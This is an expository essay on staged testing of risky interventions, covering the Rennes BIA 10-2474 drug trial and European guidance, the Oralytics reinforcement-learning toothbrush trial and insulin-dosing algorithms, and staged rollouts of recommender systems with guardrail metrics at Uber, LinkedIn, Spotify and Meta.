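Ten years later, a trial in Rennes used sentinels in one part but not in another. The drug, BIA 10-2474, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. ANSM, the French medicines agency, convened an expert committee to investigate. The committee considered the first dose of 0.25 mg cautious. Single doses then rose through eight levels to 100 mg. In each group, six people received the drug and two received a placebo, with one person from each arm dosed before the rest.

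In the next part, groups of eight took daily doses for ten days. The planned levels were 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 mg, and everyone in a group started together. The first four groups had no serious reactions. The fifth began taking 50 mg on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went into hospital in a serious condition, and he later died. The other five on the drug received their sixth dose at eight the next morning. Four of them developed neurological symptoms, and two still had problems with balance or memory when they left hospital.

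By then 84 other people had taken the drug without serious harm, but none had taken 50 mg a day. The closest were six people who had taken 20 mg a day, and six cases without serious harm still allow for a harm rate of up to 39% even at that dose. If all 84 had taken doses comparable to 50 mg a day, the rule of three would have put the harm rate below 4%.

The expert committee thought the drug had most likely accumulated in the brain and bound to something other than FAAH. Neither single doses of 100 mg nor a total of 200 mg over ten days had caused serious harm, but the injuries began after a total of 250 mg over five days.

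Animal data suggested that completely blocking FAAH in people would take 10 to 40 mg of the drug, but about 5 mg was enough. Volunteers given 50 mg were therefore taking roughly ten times the dose that already had the full intended effect, and the excess could do little except bind elsewhere. Bial did not revise the planned doses when the human data showed this.

The top dose of 100 mg rested on the assumption that the NOAEL was a safe limit. Rats had tolerated 10 mg/kg a day for three months. Dividing by 6.2 to convert to a human dose gives 1.6 mg/kg, or about 97 mg for a 60 kg person, close to the committee's own figure of 96 mg. This calculation includes no safety factor and doesn't account for the drug's intended effect.

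The investigators also assumed that the amount of drug in the blood would rise in proportion to the dose, but it rose faster from about 20 mg a day. They could not yet see this when the 50 mg group started, because the latest available blood data came from the 10 mg group. The 2.5-fold step from 20 to 50 mg was also the largest in the series. The committee recommended smaller steps towards the end of a trial, when the risk is greatest.

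Two French government inspectors, D'Autume and Duhamel (2016), confirmed in *Enquete sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la realisation* that the protocol broke no rule, but criticised how little protection it gave. Dose increases had to stop if at least half of a group had severe reactions. With two people in eight on placebo, this meant four of the six taking the drug. The protocol had no rule for halting treatment within a group.

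The inspectors also found three major failings in the response to the first volunteer's illness. Biotrial, the contractor running the trial, gave the others their next dose without checking on his condition, although he had been in hospital for more than ten hours. It didn't tell them what had happened or ask whether they still consented. Biotrial and Bial also didn't inform the regulator until 14 January.

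### What European guidance changed

After the London trial, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 on reducing risk in first-in-human trials. For high-risk drugs, it introduced a starting dose based on the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. It also advised investigators to treat volunteers one after another at first. BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk under the guideline, so Bial could base its doses on the NOAEL. The guideline gave little advice on raising the dose beyond calling for caution.

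The agency's 2017 revision, which took effect in 2018, covers early trials more broadly and no longer depends on a high-risk label. Its main changes concern the points that failed in Rennes:

- Sponsors should consider the expected biological effect as well as the NOAEL when they choose the starting dose.
- They should justify the top dose in advance, and in healthy volunteers they should normally not go beyond the point where the drug's target is saturated.
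- Sentinels should go first in every group, including groups that take repeated doses, unless the sponsor can justify leaving them out.
- The wait before treating the rest of the group should reflect how the drug behaves in the body and when reactions are likely to appear.
- Investigators should review the data from earlier groups before each increase, and change the plan if the data contradict it.
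- One serious reaction that may be due to the drug should halt treatment, and so should severe reactions in two people in a group.

These changes would probably have made a difference in Rennes. Saturation at 5 mg would have made 50 mg hard to justify, and the halting rule would have prevented the sixth dose. The sentinel rule is less certain to have helped. A wait of one or two days, which might be enough for an antibody infusion, would not have revealed an injury that appeared on the fifth day. The sponsor would have had to watch the first pair for most of a course, and the assumption about blood levels gave it no reason to do so. The guideline is also not law, so a sponsor may depart from it for reasons that regulators accept.

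### Adaptive and Bayesian designs

*ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* defines a trial's design as adaptive if its plan sets out in advance how investigators may change the trial as data accumulate. They might drop a dose, enrol more patients or stop the trial early. The treatment itself stays fixed, unlike a treatment that is a learning algorithm.

Investigators have to plan the changes because repeated looks at the data make false positives more likely. If a drug has no effect and they test the results once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If they test at five equally spaced points and stop at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. Planned designs therefore use stricter thresholds, especially for early looks.

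Knowing the interim results can also bias a trial. Doctors who learn that a treatment looks promising may enrol different patients or judge symptoms differently. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a summary of earlier guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends hiding design changes from investigators and participants as far as possible. For instance, if the target number of patients rises after an interim analysis, the clinics might learn only that enrolment has not yet reached its target.

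The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards, endorsed a draft text on adaptive trials for public consultation on 25 June 2025. The draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), says that adaptive designs can speed up drug development without lowering standards. According to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the draft is about confirmatory trials, the large studies that test whether a treatment works. It therefore gives little guidance on how fast the dose may rise in a first human trial.

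In September 2025, the FDA published the same text under the title *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), as a non-binding draft not for implementation. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies welcomed the draft overall but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, arguing that conventional designs seem to need less justification. The objection is reasonable where the conventional design is the weaker one, as the 3+3 design often is.

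Bayesian designs, such as the continual reassessment method, combine new data with a prior, a statement of what investigators believed beforehand. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, issued in January 2026, is also a non-binding draft. It focuses on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. The FDA lists other uses, such as choosing doses for later trials and deciding earlier whether an adaptive trial has succeeded or become futile.

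The choice of prior can change the answer considerably. Suppose 30 of 100 patients improved in an old trial and 12 of 30 improved in a new one. The new trial alone gives a rate of 40%. If each old patient counts as half a new one, the estimate falls to 27 out of 80, or 34%, and if each counts fully, it falls to 32%. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), sponsors will have to justify using old data this way and define success in advance. They will also have to show how often the design would reach wrong conclusions, usually by simulation, and give regulators enough detail to check the computations.

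### What the caution costs

In the earlier example with five doses, a 3+3 trial treats about 15 patients on average, and 73% of them receive less than the target dose. Many patients in such trials have advanced cancer and no other treatment left. A dose too low to help still exposes them to side effects and takes up some of the little time they may have left.

Investigators can still start at a low dose while giving fewer patients too little of the drug. They can treat one patient at a time at the lowest doses and switch to groups of three once moderate side effects appear. The continual reassessment method can also move patients towards the target dose sooner. Some patients will still receive too little, because nobody knows which doses are too low until someone has taken them.

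Waiting also delays treatments that work. If the sentinels in Rennes had completed a ten-day course before the rest of their group began, the six repeated-dose groups would have needed about 60 extra days. For a drug that will save 1,000 lives a year, a 60-day delay would lead to about 160 deaths. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches approval, so the expected loss when trials begin is about 16 lives. On numbers alone, it is hard to justify that loss to protect a few volunteers.

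However, few drugs save so many lives, and BIA 10-2474 was unlikely to be one of them. In one test on mice, the highest dose reduced signs of pain by 41%, compared with 76% for gabapentin, an existing drug. Healthy volunteers also get no medical benefit to offset the risk, so there is a case for protecting them even if it leaves future patients somewhat worse off.

Accidents also cause delays. D'Autume and Duhamel warned that if the cause of the injuries in Rennes remained unknown, precaution could hold back promising research. TeGenero, the company behind TGN1412, went bankrupt within months of the London trial. Years later, researchers in Russia gave the same antibody to healthy volunteers, starting at a thousandth of the London dose. Tabares, Berr and colleagues (2014) reported no cytokine storm in these volunteers.

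## Learning algorithms tested as medical treatments

Phase I results for a drug still apply in phase III because the drug is the same, but a learning algorithm may finish a trial with a different policy from the one it started with. Investigators can still keep constant how the algorithm learns and which actions it can take, so consent, analysis and approval have to be based on those two things.

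The Oralytics trial, which ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024, is a well-documented, low-stakes example. Participants were dental patients at risk of disease, and each received an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed, an online reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that keeps learning while in use) decided whether the app should send a prompt. A prompt might offer feedback on earlier brushing or the chance to win a gift.

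### Designing the algorithm in simulation

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the designers started with data from an earlier study, in which 32 people used older versions of the toothbrush and app for 28 days but received no messages. The data showed how people brush but not how they respond to a prompt, so the designers had to build assumed responses into their simulators.

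The designers chose a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an action for its immediate reward and doesn't model how the action changes later situations. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that bandits run reliably and stably, which matters in a clinical trial. A plain bandit wouldn't account for the annoyance that frequent prompts cause, so the designers set the reward to the seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty if the person had recently received many prompts.

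The designers also had to decide whether participants should share one model. Each person took part for 70 days and so supplied only 140 decisions, which is little data for learning about each person separately. With full pooling, the algorithm learns one policy from everybody's data. The designers expected people to respond differently, but they adopted full pooling because it gave better average brushing than separate learning in every version of their simulator.

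After the trial, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a new simulator, fitted to the participants' data, to check the choice to pool (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Over 500 simulated trials, people brushed for an average of 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference is larger than the simulation error, but a third of a second is unlikely to affect dental health, and pooling makes the statistical analysis harder.

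### Limits on the algorithm, and consent

A pilot with ten people ran in spring 2023, and the main trial began that autumn. In the main trial, the algorithm used the time of day, the person's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated its policy with all the data so far. The algorithm sent prompts more often when they were more likely to help.

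*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the probability of a prompt always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. Over 140 decisions, a participant could expect between 28 and 112 prompts, whatever the algorithm learned. These limits ensured that analysts could compare sending a prompt with not sending one in similar situations. However, the algorithm had to keep sending prompts with a probability of at least 0.2, even where it had correctly learned that they were useless.

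Limits like these also make informed consent possible. Staff in a drug trial can tell volunteers which doses they may receive, but Oralytics staff couldn't have told participants how many prompts to expect in week eight, because that depended on how other people responded. They could describe the kinds of message and the maximum of two a day, and explain that each person's data would affect how the app treated others. Consent on these terms is reasonable if every policy within the limits is acceptable. In an insulin trial, a range covering every dose the algorithm might ever choose would be too wide to reassure participants, so investigators would need a narrower range, and fresh consent before widening it.

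### Faults and fallback rules

Trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their treatments in advance, and improvised changes to an algorithm make it hard to say what the trial tested. The Oralytics team therefore wrote three fallback rules beforehand:

- Every morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch the latest schedule, it used the last one it had.
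- If the system couldn't prepare a schedule from the current policy, it scheduled each prompt with probability 0.5.
- If data were missing or malformed, the system stored what it had but left it out of the update.

A coin toss thus served as the baseline policy. The system recorded seven faults that triggered a fallback:

| Date | Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Database could not be read | 1 | Random prompts |
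| 16–17 November | Algorithm unavailable | 23 | Last saved schedule |
| 17 November | Database could not be read | 1 | Random prompts |
| 25–30 November | App data missing | 1 | Data left out |
| 15–16 December | App data missing | 1 | Data left out |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm unavailable | 24 | Last saved schedule |
| 21 February | Database could not be read | 5 | Random prompts |

The team had still not found the cause of the database fault when it published its account. One of the gaps in the app data occurred because, as more people joined, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit in the system that supplied it. A pilot with ten people is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault.

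The fallback rules did not cover every failure. Once, the central software stopped waiting before it had received everyone's schedule and sent blank ones to some participants. Clinical staff noticed because only a few people had prompts scheduled. A separate fault in saving data made the records of seven participants unusable.

Trella and colleagues also monitored MiWaves, a trial of a similar algorithm for 122 young adults who used cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list didn't change, so the app gave some people the treatment meant for someone else. The team fixed this within a day, but the same fault in a system that sets insulin doses could kill someone.

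### When to stop a learning algorithm

Sentinel dosing does not protect participants from a bad update when learning is pooled across them, because the update reaches every current participant at once. Investigators therefore need rules for restoring an earlier policy and for ending the trial. They also have to decide whether the algorithm should keep data gathered under the bad policy.

In Oralytics, staff checked every day for too many or too few prompts. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, classed an unreasonable number of prompts as a "red" fault, the most severe of three levels. For example, staff were to be alerted if someone received a prompt at all 14 decisions in a week, which has only a 4% chance of happening even at the maximum prompt probability of 0.8. They never found a case. The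 check covered only the number of prompts, so a policy that sent a normal number at times when they made brushing worse would have passed.

### What the trial found

The main trial enrolled 79 people, and 72 of them had usable data. BiotechHunter's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 98 participants, nine more than the pilot and the main trial combined.

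Trella and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm had really learned when prompts help. They chose 16 situations. For each one, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial. They highlight three results:

- In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, the algorithm learned that a prompt helps. The simulated trials rarely produced estimates like these, so the learning was probably real.
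- In the morning, for people who already brushed well and had opened the app, it learned that a prompt doesn't help. This was probably real too.
- In the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, received more prompts and not opened the app, its estimates rose steadily as if it were learning. The simulated trials produced the same pattern by chance.

The last result is a useful warning, since a graph of the algorithm's estimates would have convinced most readers that it was learning.

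None of this shows that Oralytics improves brushing. The trial had no untreated group, because everyone received the app. Its registered main aim was to test whether sending a prompt improves brushing, and Trella and colleagues left that analysis to a later paper. A randomised trial should test the whole treatment better. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives a planned enrolment of 230 people and dates from January 2026 to September 2027. All participants will use the toothbrush and an app, but only one group will receive personalised coaching.

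### Why standard statistics can fail

Standard methods assume that one participant's treatment doesn't depend on another's results. Pooling participants' data breaks this assumption. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting problems can persist no matter how many people take part.

For example, suppose prompts have no average effect in the first week. The algorithm compares people who received prompts with those who didn't, then raises the probability of a prompt to 0.8 if the difference is positive and lowers it to 0.2 if it is negative. Because there is no true effect, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose that after weeks of heavy prompting a prompt shortens brushing by five seconds, while after light prompting it lengthens brushing by five seconds. Half of such trials would then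 show that prompts do harm and half that they help, no matter how many people were enrolled.

Oralytics reduced this problem by making the probability change gradually with the estimated benefit. In a large trial with no true effect, the estimate would be close to zero, and the probability would settle near the same value each time the trial was repeated. The proofs apply to trials where everyone joins at once. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that the main ideas carry over to gradual recruitment, which Oralytics used.

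### What it means to pass a stage

About five people joined Oralytics every two weeks and stayed for ten weeks, so roughly 25 took part at any time. The policy was updated every Sunday, and each version made about 350 decisions, or 14 per person, before the next update. If none of the 25 people were harmed in a week, that week's policy could still harm up to 11% of people, at 95% confidence (the rule of three approximates this bound). Earlier weeks add some evidence, but they tested other policies.

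Although the learning procedure stayed the same throughout, a trial with full pooling is only one run of it, which is weak evidence that the procedure is safe. A second run might have led to a different policy. Even after three runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 63%. The limits on the algorithm are therefore better evidence of safety than its record. If prompting at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 does no harm, the policies in between are probably harmless too.

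The next stage will test a different procedure, because the team redevelops the algorithm between trials. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend this cycle of deploying an algorithm, analysing the results and deploying a revised version. The cycle is a sensible way to improve a treatment, but each revision makes the earlier evidence less applicable.

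### Algorithms that set doses

Insulin dosing needs tighter limits than toothbrushing prompts, because too little insulin leaves blood glucose dangerously high and too much can make it dangerously low within hours. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) proposes an algorithm designed to learn doses while keeping glucose within a safe range. It adapts SafeOpt, which enforces only a lower limit, to enforce an upper limit as well.

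Like SafeOpt, ESCADA starts from doses known to be safe and draws a confidence band around its predictions, here of the glucose level after each dose. It adds a new dose *d′* to the safe set if some safe dose *d* satisfies both conditions:

(bottom of the band at *d*) − *L* × (distance between *d* and *d′*) ≥ lowest safe level

(top of the band at *d*) + *L* × (distance between *d* and *d′*) ≤ highest safe level.

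*L* is again the slope bound. Suppose the safe range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, a dose of 5 units should leave glucose between 120 and 150, and each unit changes glucose by at most 20. The lower condition allows the dose to change by 2.5 units and the upper one by 1.5. Both conditions must hold, so ESCADA certifies doses from 3.5 to 6.5 units. This is stricter than necessary for larger doses, because the rule does not account for more insulin lowering glucose.

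ESCADA recommends the safe dose with the predicted result closest to the target level, choosing only among doses whose bands contain that level. If there are none, it tries the safe dose with the widest band. Demirel and colleagues prove a safety guarantee like SafeOpt's, under similar assumptions, but the proof needs an extremely wide band. For the 30th dose, with a 5% allowed error and γ set to 1, their formula extends the band about 280 standard deviations in each direction, so the algorithm would certify almost no new doses as safe. They tested it only on simulated patients.

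In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a dose-setting algorithm, which learned its policy from hospital records before treating patients. They first tested it on records, then compared its doses with doctors' doses in a blinded review, and finally used it to treat 16 hospital patients. Doctors reviewed the algorithm's doses and could override them. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

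The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway. None of the sixteen patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but that is still consistent with a true rate of 17%. The results also depended on both the algorithm and the doctors. If the doctors corrected dangerous doses, the algorithm could do worse without them.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it significantly changes an authorised medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without another application.

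The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a glucose predictor every three months and release each new version only if its error on a separate set of patients stays below a stated limit.

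The guidance covers both automatic and manual changes to a device's software, so a plan can in principle allow the device to learn while in use. But the changes must be specific, keep the device within its intended use and pass tests that the manufacturer set in advance. These requirements suit planned updates much better than continuous learning, because an algorithm that changed its policy after every patient would have to pass the tests each time.

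The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Once it applies to medical devices, a system that continues to learn will not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified at the initial assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the rules for medical devices. In 2023, the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on five guiding principles for such plans, but these have no legal force.

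### Whether to freeze the algorithm

Freezing an algorithm before approval makes the evidence for it easier to interpret, but stops it from learning from the people it treats. Gazi and colleagues point out that new patients may differ from earlier ones, and that society and digital health technology change within a few years. A frozen policy may therefore gradually become a worse treatment. The counterargument is that an algorithm that keeps learning changes faster than evidence about each version can be gathered, as happened with the weekly policies in Oralytics.

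The case against letting an algorithm learn during use is stronger when one bad decision can cause serious harm. Oralytics could reasonably learn during use because an unnecessary prompt takes only a few seconds of attention. The size of the benefit from learning is still unknown because the trial had no group with a frozen policy. For insulin, a developer would need good evidence of a large benefit before letting an algorithm change a policy shared by thousands of patients.

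The iLet, an automated insulin pump, uses a fixed algorithm to adapt its doses to its user. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) compared 219 people who used the device with 107 who received standard care. Over 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Severe hypoglycaemia occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 times without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because each pump learned only from its own user, the trial tested the learning procedure 219 times, whereas the Oralytics trial tested its procedure once.

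## Recommender systems released to a growing share of users

A recommender system chooses the posts, videos or songs that people see. It usually applies one policy to everyone, so a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people within hours, whereas an insulin pump that learns from one person can harm only that person. Platforms therefore try changes on a small share of users first. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports that the company runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, across 750 million users.

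The central part of a recommender is its ranking algorithm. It predicts how likely a user is to watch, like or share each candidate item, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items first. A new version may predict better, or it may weight the same predictions differently.

### From logged data to live users

Engineers usually begin by comparing the new algorithm with the old one on logged data. Reweighting the logs to estimate how the new algorithm would have performed works poorly for whole feeds. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten places from 1,000 posts, so the logs almost never contain the feed the new algorithm would have shown. Engineers therefore have to judge items one at a time, or check how well the algorithm predicts recorded clicks. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes an automated path from research to launch, reports that some launch candidates with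 good enough offline scores were blocked because they worsened protected measures.

The next step is a randomised test on live users. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested a new recommender for part of its local-services advertising from 3 to 10 September 2026. According to *OneLatent* (2026), 5% of traffic went to the new system and another 5% stayed on the old one as a control. Impressions rose by 2.6% and advertising spending by 5.2%, and Kuaishou then released the system to all traffic. These figures measure advertising results and don't show whether users were better off.

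### Uber's rule for raising the share

Many companies raise the share of users in several steps, which they call a ramp. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a procedure from the ride-hailing company Uber that applies to any change in an app. In one example, the new version goes to 1% of users on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Until the last step, a control group as large as the group with the new version keeps the old version, which serves as the baseline policy.

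As the release expands, the system monitors guardrail measures, which must not get worse, whatever the change is meant to improve. Uber's examples include the share of sessions with a successful login, with an order or with a crash. One algorithm checks whether the change has made these measures worse, and another sets how far to raise the share of users who get the change.

Uber's engineers tried three rules for raising the share. The simplest follows a timetable, and another aims for enough data to detect a chosen size of damage. The third limits risk directly. If *N* is the total number of users exposed by the end of the next stage, and δ is the change in the guardrail measure, the rule is

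P(*N* × δ ≤ −*C* | data) ≤ *R*.

*C* is the largest loss the company will tolerate and *R* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Suppose 70% of users normally return to an app the next day, the company will accept losing 1,000 of these returning users, and *R* is 10%. After a first stage with 10,000 users in each group, the rule gives the following limits if the engineers assume nothing beforehand:

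| Observed change in the share who return | Total users the rule allows | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Up 0.5 points | 303,000 | 293,000 |
| None | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| Down 0.5 points | 75,000 | 65,000 |
| Down 1 point | 55,000 | 45,000 |

Even if engineers observe no change, there is a 10% chance that the true drop is 0.83 points or more. A drop of that size would mean 1,000 fewer returning users once 120,000 people have the new version, so exposure has to stop there until more data arrive. Engineers can also start by assuming that a change does harm, which makes the early stages smaller.

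The ramp slows as it proceeds, because quadrupling the data only halves the uncertainty. If the observed change stays at zero, the permitted total rises to 418,000 and then 778,000, but it never passes about 1.45 million. A service with 100 million users would need a larger *C* or evidence of a benefit to exceed that. In Uber's design, the risk rule also applies only up to 50% of users. The last step, from 50% to everyone, is the largest single increase in exposure, and it depends instead on whether the test had enough data to detect damage of the chosen size.

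If the monitoring algorithm detects damage, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can switch everyone back to the old version. Zhao and colleagues tested this on real data by adding an artificial deterioration that averaged 5%. Over 200 runs, the risk-based ramp detected it 99% of the time, after an average of 44 hours and about 9,400 users. A slow timetable took 58 hours and about 11,100 users. Although the risk-based ramp was faster, losses exceeded the tolerance in 12% of runs under both methods.

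*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn calculates the risk of releasing a change to more users. The risk is the size of the effect, multiplied by the share of users the change can affect and by the share of traffic in the next stage. If a change moves a measure by 4%, can affect a tenth of users and would go to a quarter of traffic, the risk is 0.1%. The owners of each measure decide how much risk is tolerable. Both shares have minimum values, so that a severe effect on a small group does not look negligible.

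If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, LinkedIn's algorithm recommends raising the share of users who receive the change. It allows up to a 20% chance of clearing a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is tolerable. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. That is reasonable for crashes and lost clicks, but it would be a poor rule for harms that appear slowly.

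### Checking the results every hour

Testing a change repeatedly causes false alarms here, as it does in drug trials. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run every hour for a week, would wrongly reject a harmless change roughly 40% of the time. Repeated testing also makes it easier for a risky change to pass. If LinkedIn tested every day and raised the share of users as soon as the risk looked low, the change would have several chances to look safe.

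A sequential test allows repeated checks. Uber's version calculates the ratio of how well the data fit a range of possible effects to how well they fit no effect. If there is no effect, this ratio averages 1 however long the test runs, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The system can therefore check the data any number of times and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, without the chance of a false alarm exceeding 5%.

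This freedom makes the test less sensitive at any one moment. With 10,000 users in each group, as in the table, a single ordinary test would flag a drop of 1.3 points in the share who return, while a sequential test tuned to differences of about 2 points would flag only a drop of at least 2.0. The calculation also assumes independent observations, but one person may open an app many times a day. Uber's engineers found that ignoring this produced too many false alarms. They correct for it by dividing users into ten groups and recalculating the result with each group left out in turn.

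Recent work tries to recover some of the lost speed. *Let Them Peek* (2026) proposes a limited number of planned looks at the data, as in drug trials, and reports that this cut the expected length of experiments by 43%. Other work deals with delayed harm, such as a memory leak that crashes a device only when its memory runs out, so that a faulty version can look healthy at first. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) adapts sequential testing to such delays and applies it to data from a real canary release.

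### Guardrails in practice

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify requires guardrail metrics in every experiment. Some, such as app stability, apply across the company, and others apply only to one part of the app. The 42% is hard to interpret because Rydberg first attributes all these rollbacks to worsened guardrail metrics but later includes changes that failed to improve their target. The article also promotes Spotify's testing software. Even so, it is good evidence that many changes look worse after a test than their designers expected.

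Adding guardrails makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of clearing such a change, all ten will clear it only 11% of the time. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* therefore recommends making each guardrail test more sensitive as the number of guardrails grows.

Meta automates more of the decision. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a compulsory check on every change to the company's code or settings. At each stage, the check compares the updated machines with the rest, and most failures trigger an automatic rollback. False alarms had been so common that engineers stopped investigating them. Over a year, better checks reduced the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. The checks mainly cover errors, crashes, delays and computing load, so they protect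 the service from failure but provide little evidence about how a working feed affects its users.

Other companies will consider releasing a change that worsens a guardrail metric. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose, write and test changes to Kuaishou's recommender. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release, which together increased the time people spent in the app by 0.56%. If a change severely worsens a guardrail metric, it is blocked. If the damage is moderate, the change goes to human review, where a large enough benefit can outweigh the damage. This avoids discarding good changes over small losses, but it also lets the company accept harm to users in exchange for revenue without anyone outside knowing.

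Small losses can also get through without an exception. A change that shows no significant effect in a test may still have a slightly negative one, and a platform that releases hundreds of such changes may accumulate considerable damage. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a central review board that decides in advance how much expected loss the company will accept from a launch. The reform is sensible, though the board would still be part of the company.

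### A harm that strikes one user in 100,000

Suppose an update causes a serious relapse of an otherwise stable eating disorder or depression in one in 100,000 users, on average. A stage of 100,000 users would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. If the platform released the update to 10 million people, it would harm about 100 of them. By the rule of three, a stage needs about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

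Even if the update causes a user to relapse, the platform probably won't recognise it. Suppose 100 users in every 100,000 would have relapsed during the test anyway, and the update raises this to 101. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the platform would need about 160 million people in each group and a record of who relapsed. Crashes are much easier to trace because the app records each one along with the version that was running.

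### What a small share leaves out

A ramp also misses harm that depends on how many people have the new version. In a 1% test, a user with 200 friends has two friends in the test on average, but after full release all 200 have the new version. Effects that pass from one user to another, called spillover, can therefore be almost absent from the test.

An experiment on Facebook measured how much a message shown to some users can also affect their friends. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) studied a message that about 60 million Americans saw on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. It encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. The researchers estimated that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends.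 Simply comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't would have missed about four fifths of the effect.

Platforms can reduce spillover between users by giving whole towns or groups of friends the same version, but they then have far fewer independent groups to compare. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) instead calculates how far spillover could distort a guardrail estimate, subtracts that amount from the estimate, and keeps the existing policy unless a candidate still passes.

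Learning algorithms can also affect each other through shared data. If only one algorithm explores, its results suffer when it tries unpopular items, but both algorithms learn from the data. The test can then favour the worse algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines when this happens and proposes a way to detect it from changes in overall performance during the ramp.

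Many recommenders also keep retraining, which weakens the evidence from earlier stages. Operators could freeze the policy between stages, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, by Qiao, Yin and colleagues, proves that frequent updates aren't always necessary. Its algorithm achieves nearly the same regret as one that adapts constantly, and the number of policy changes grows only with log log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. That is 2.6 for a million rounds and 3.3 for a trillion. However, the number of policy changes is also proportional to the number of states and actions, which is enormous for a real recommender.

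People who make content respond to a ranking only when it affects enough of their audience. If a new algorithm would double the readership of angry posts, a 1% test raises it by about 1%, too little for most writers to notice. After full release, they have a strong reason to write more angry posts. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents about a 2018 change that favoured posts with many comments and reshares. One Polish political party had told the company that it raised its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the change. This is one party's estimate, but a test on a small share of users could not have revealed the response.

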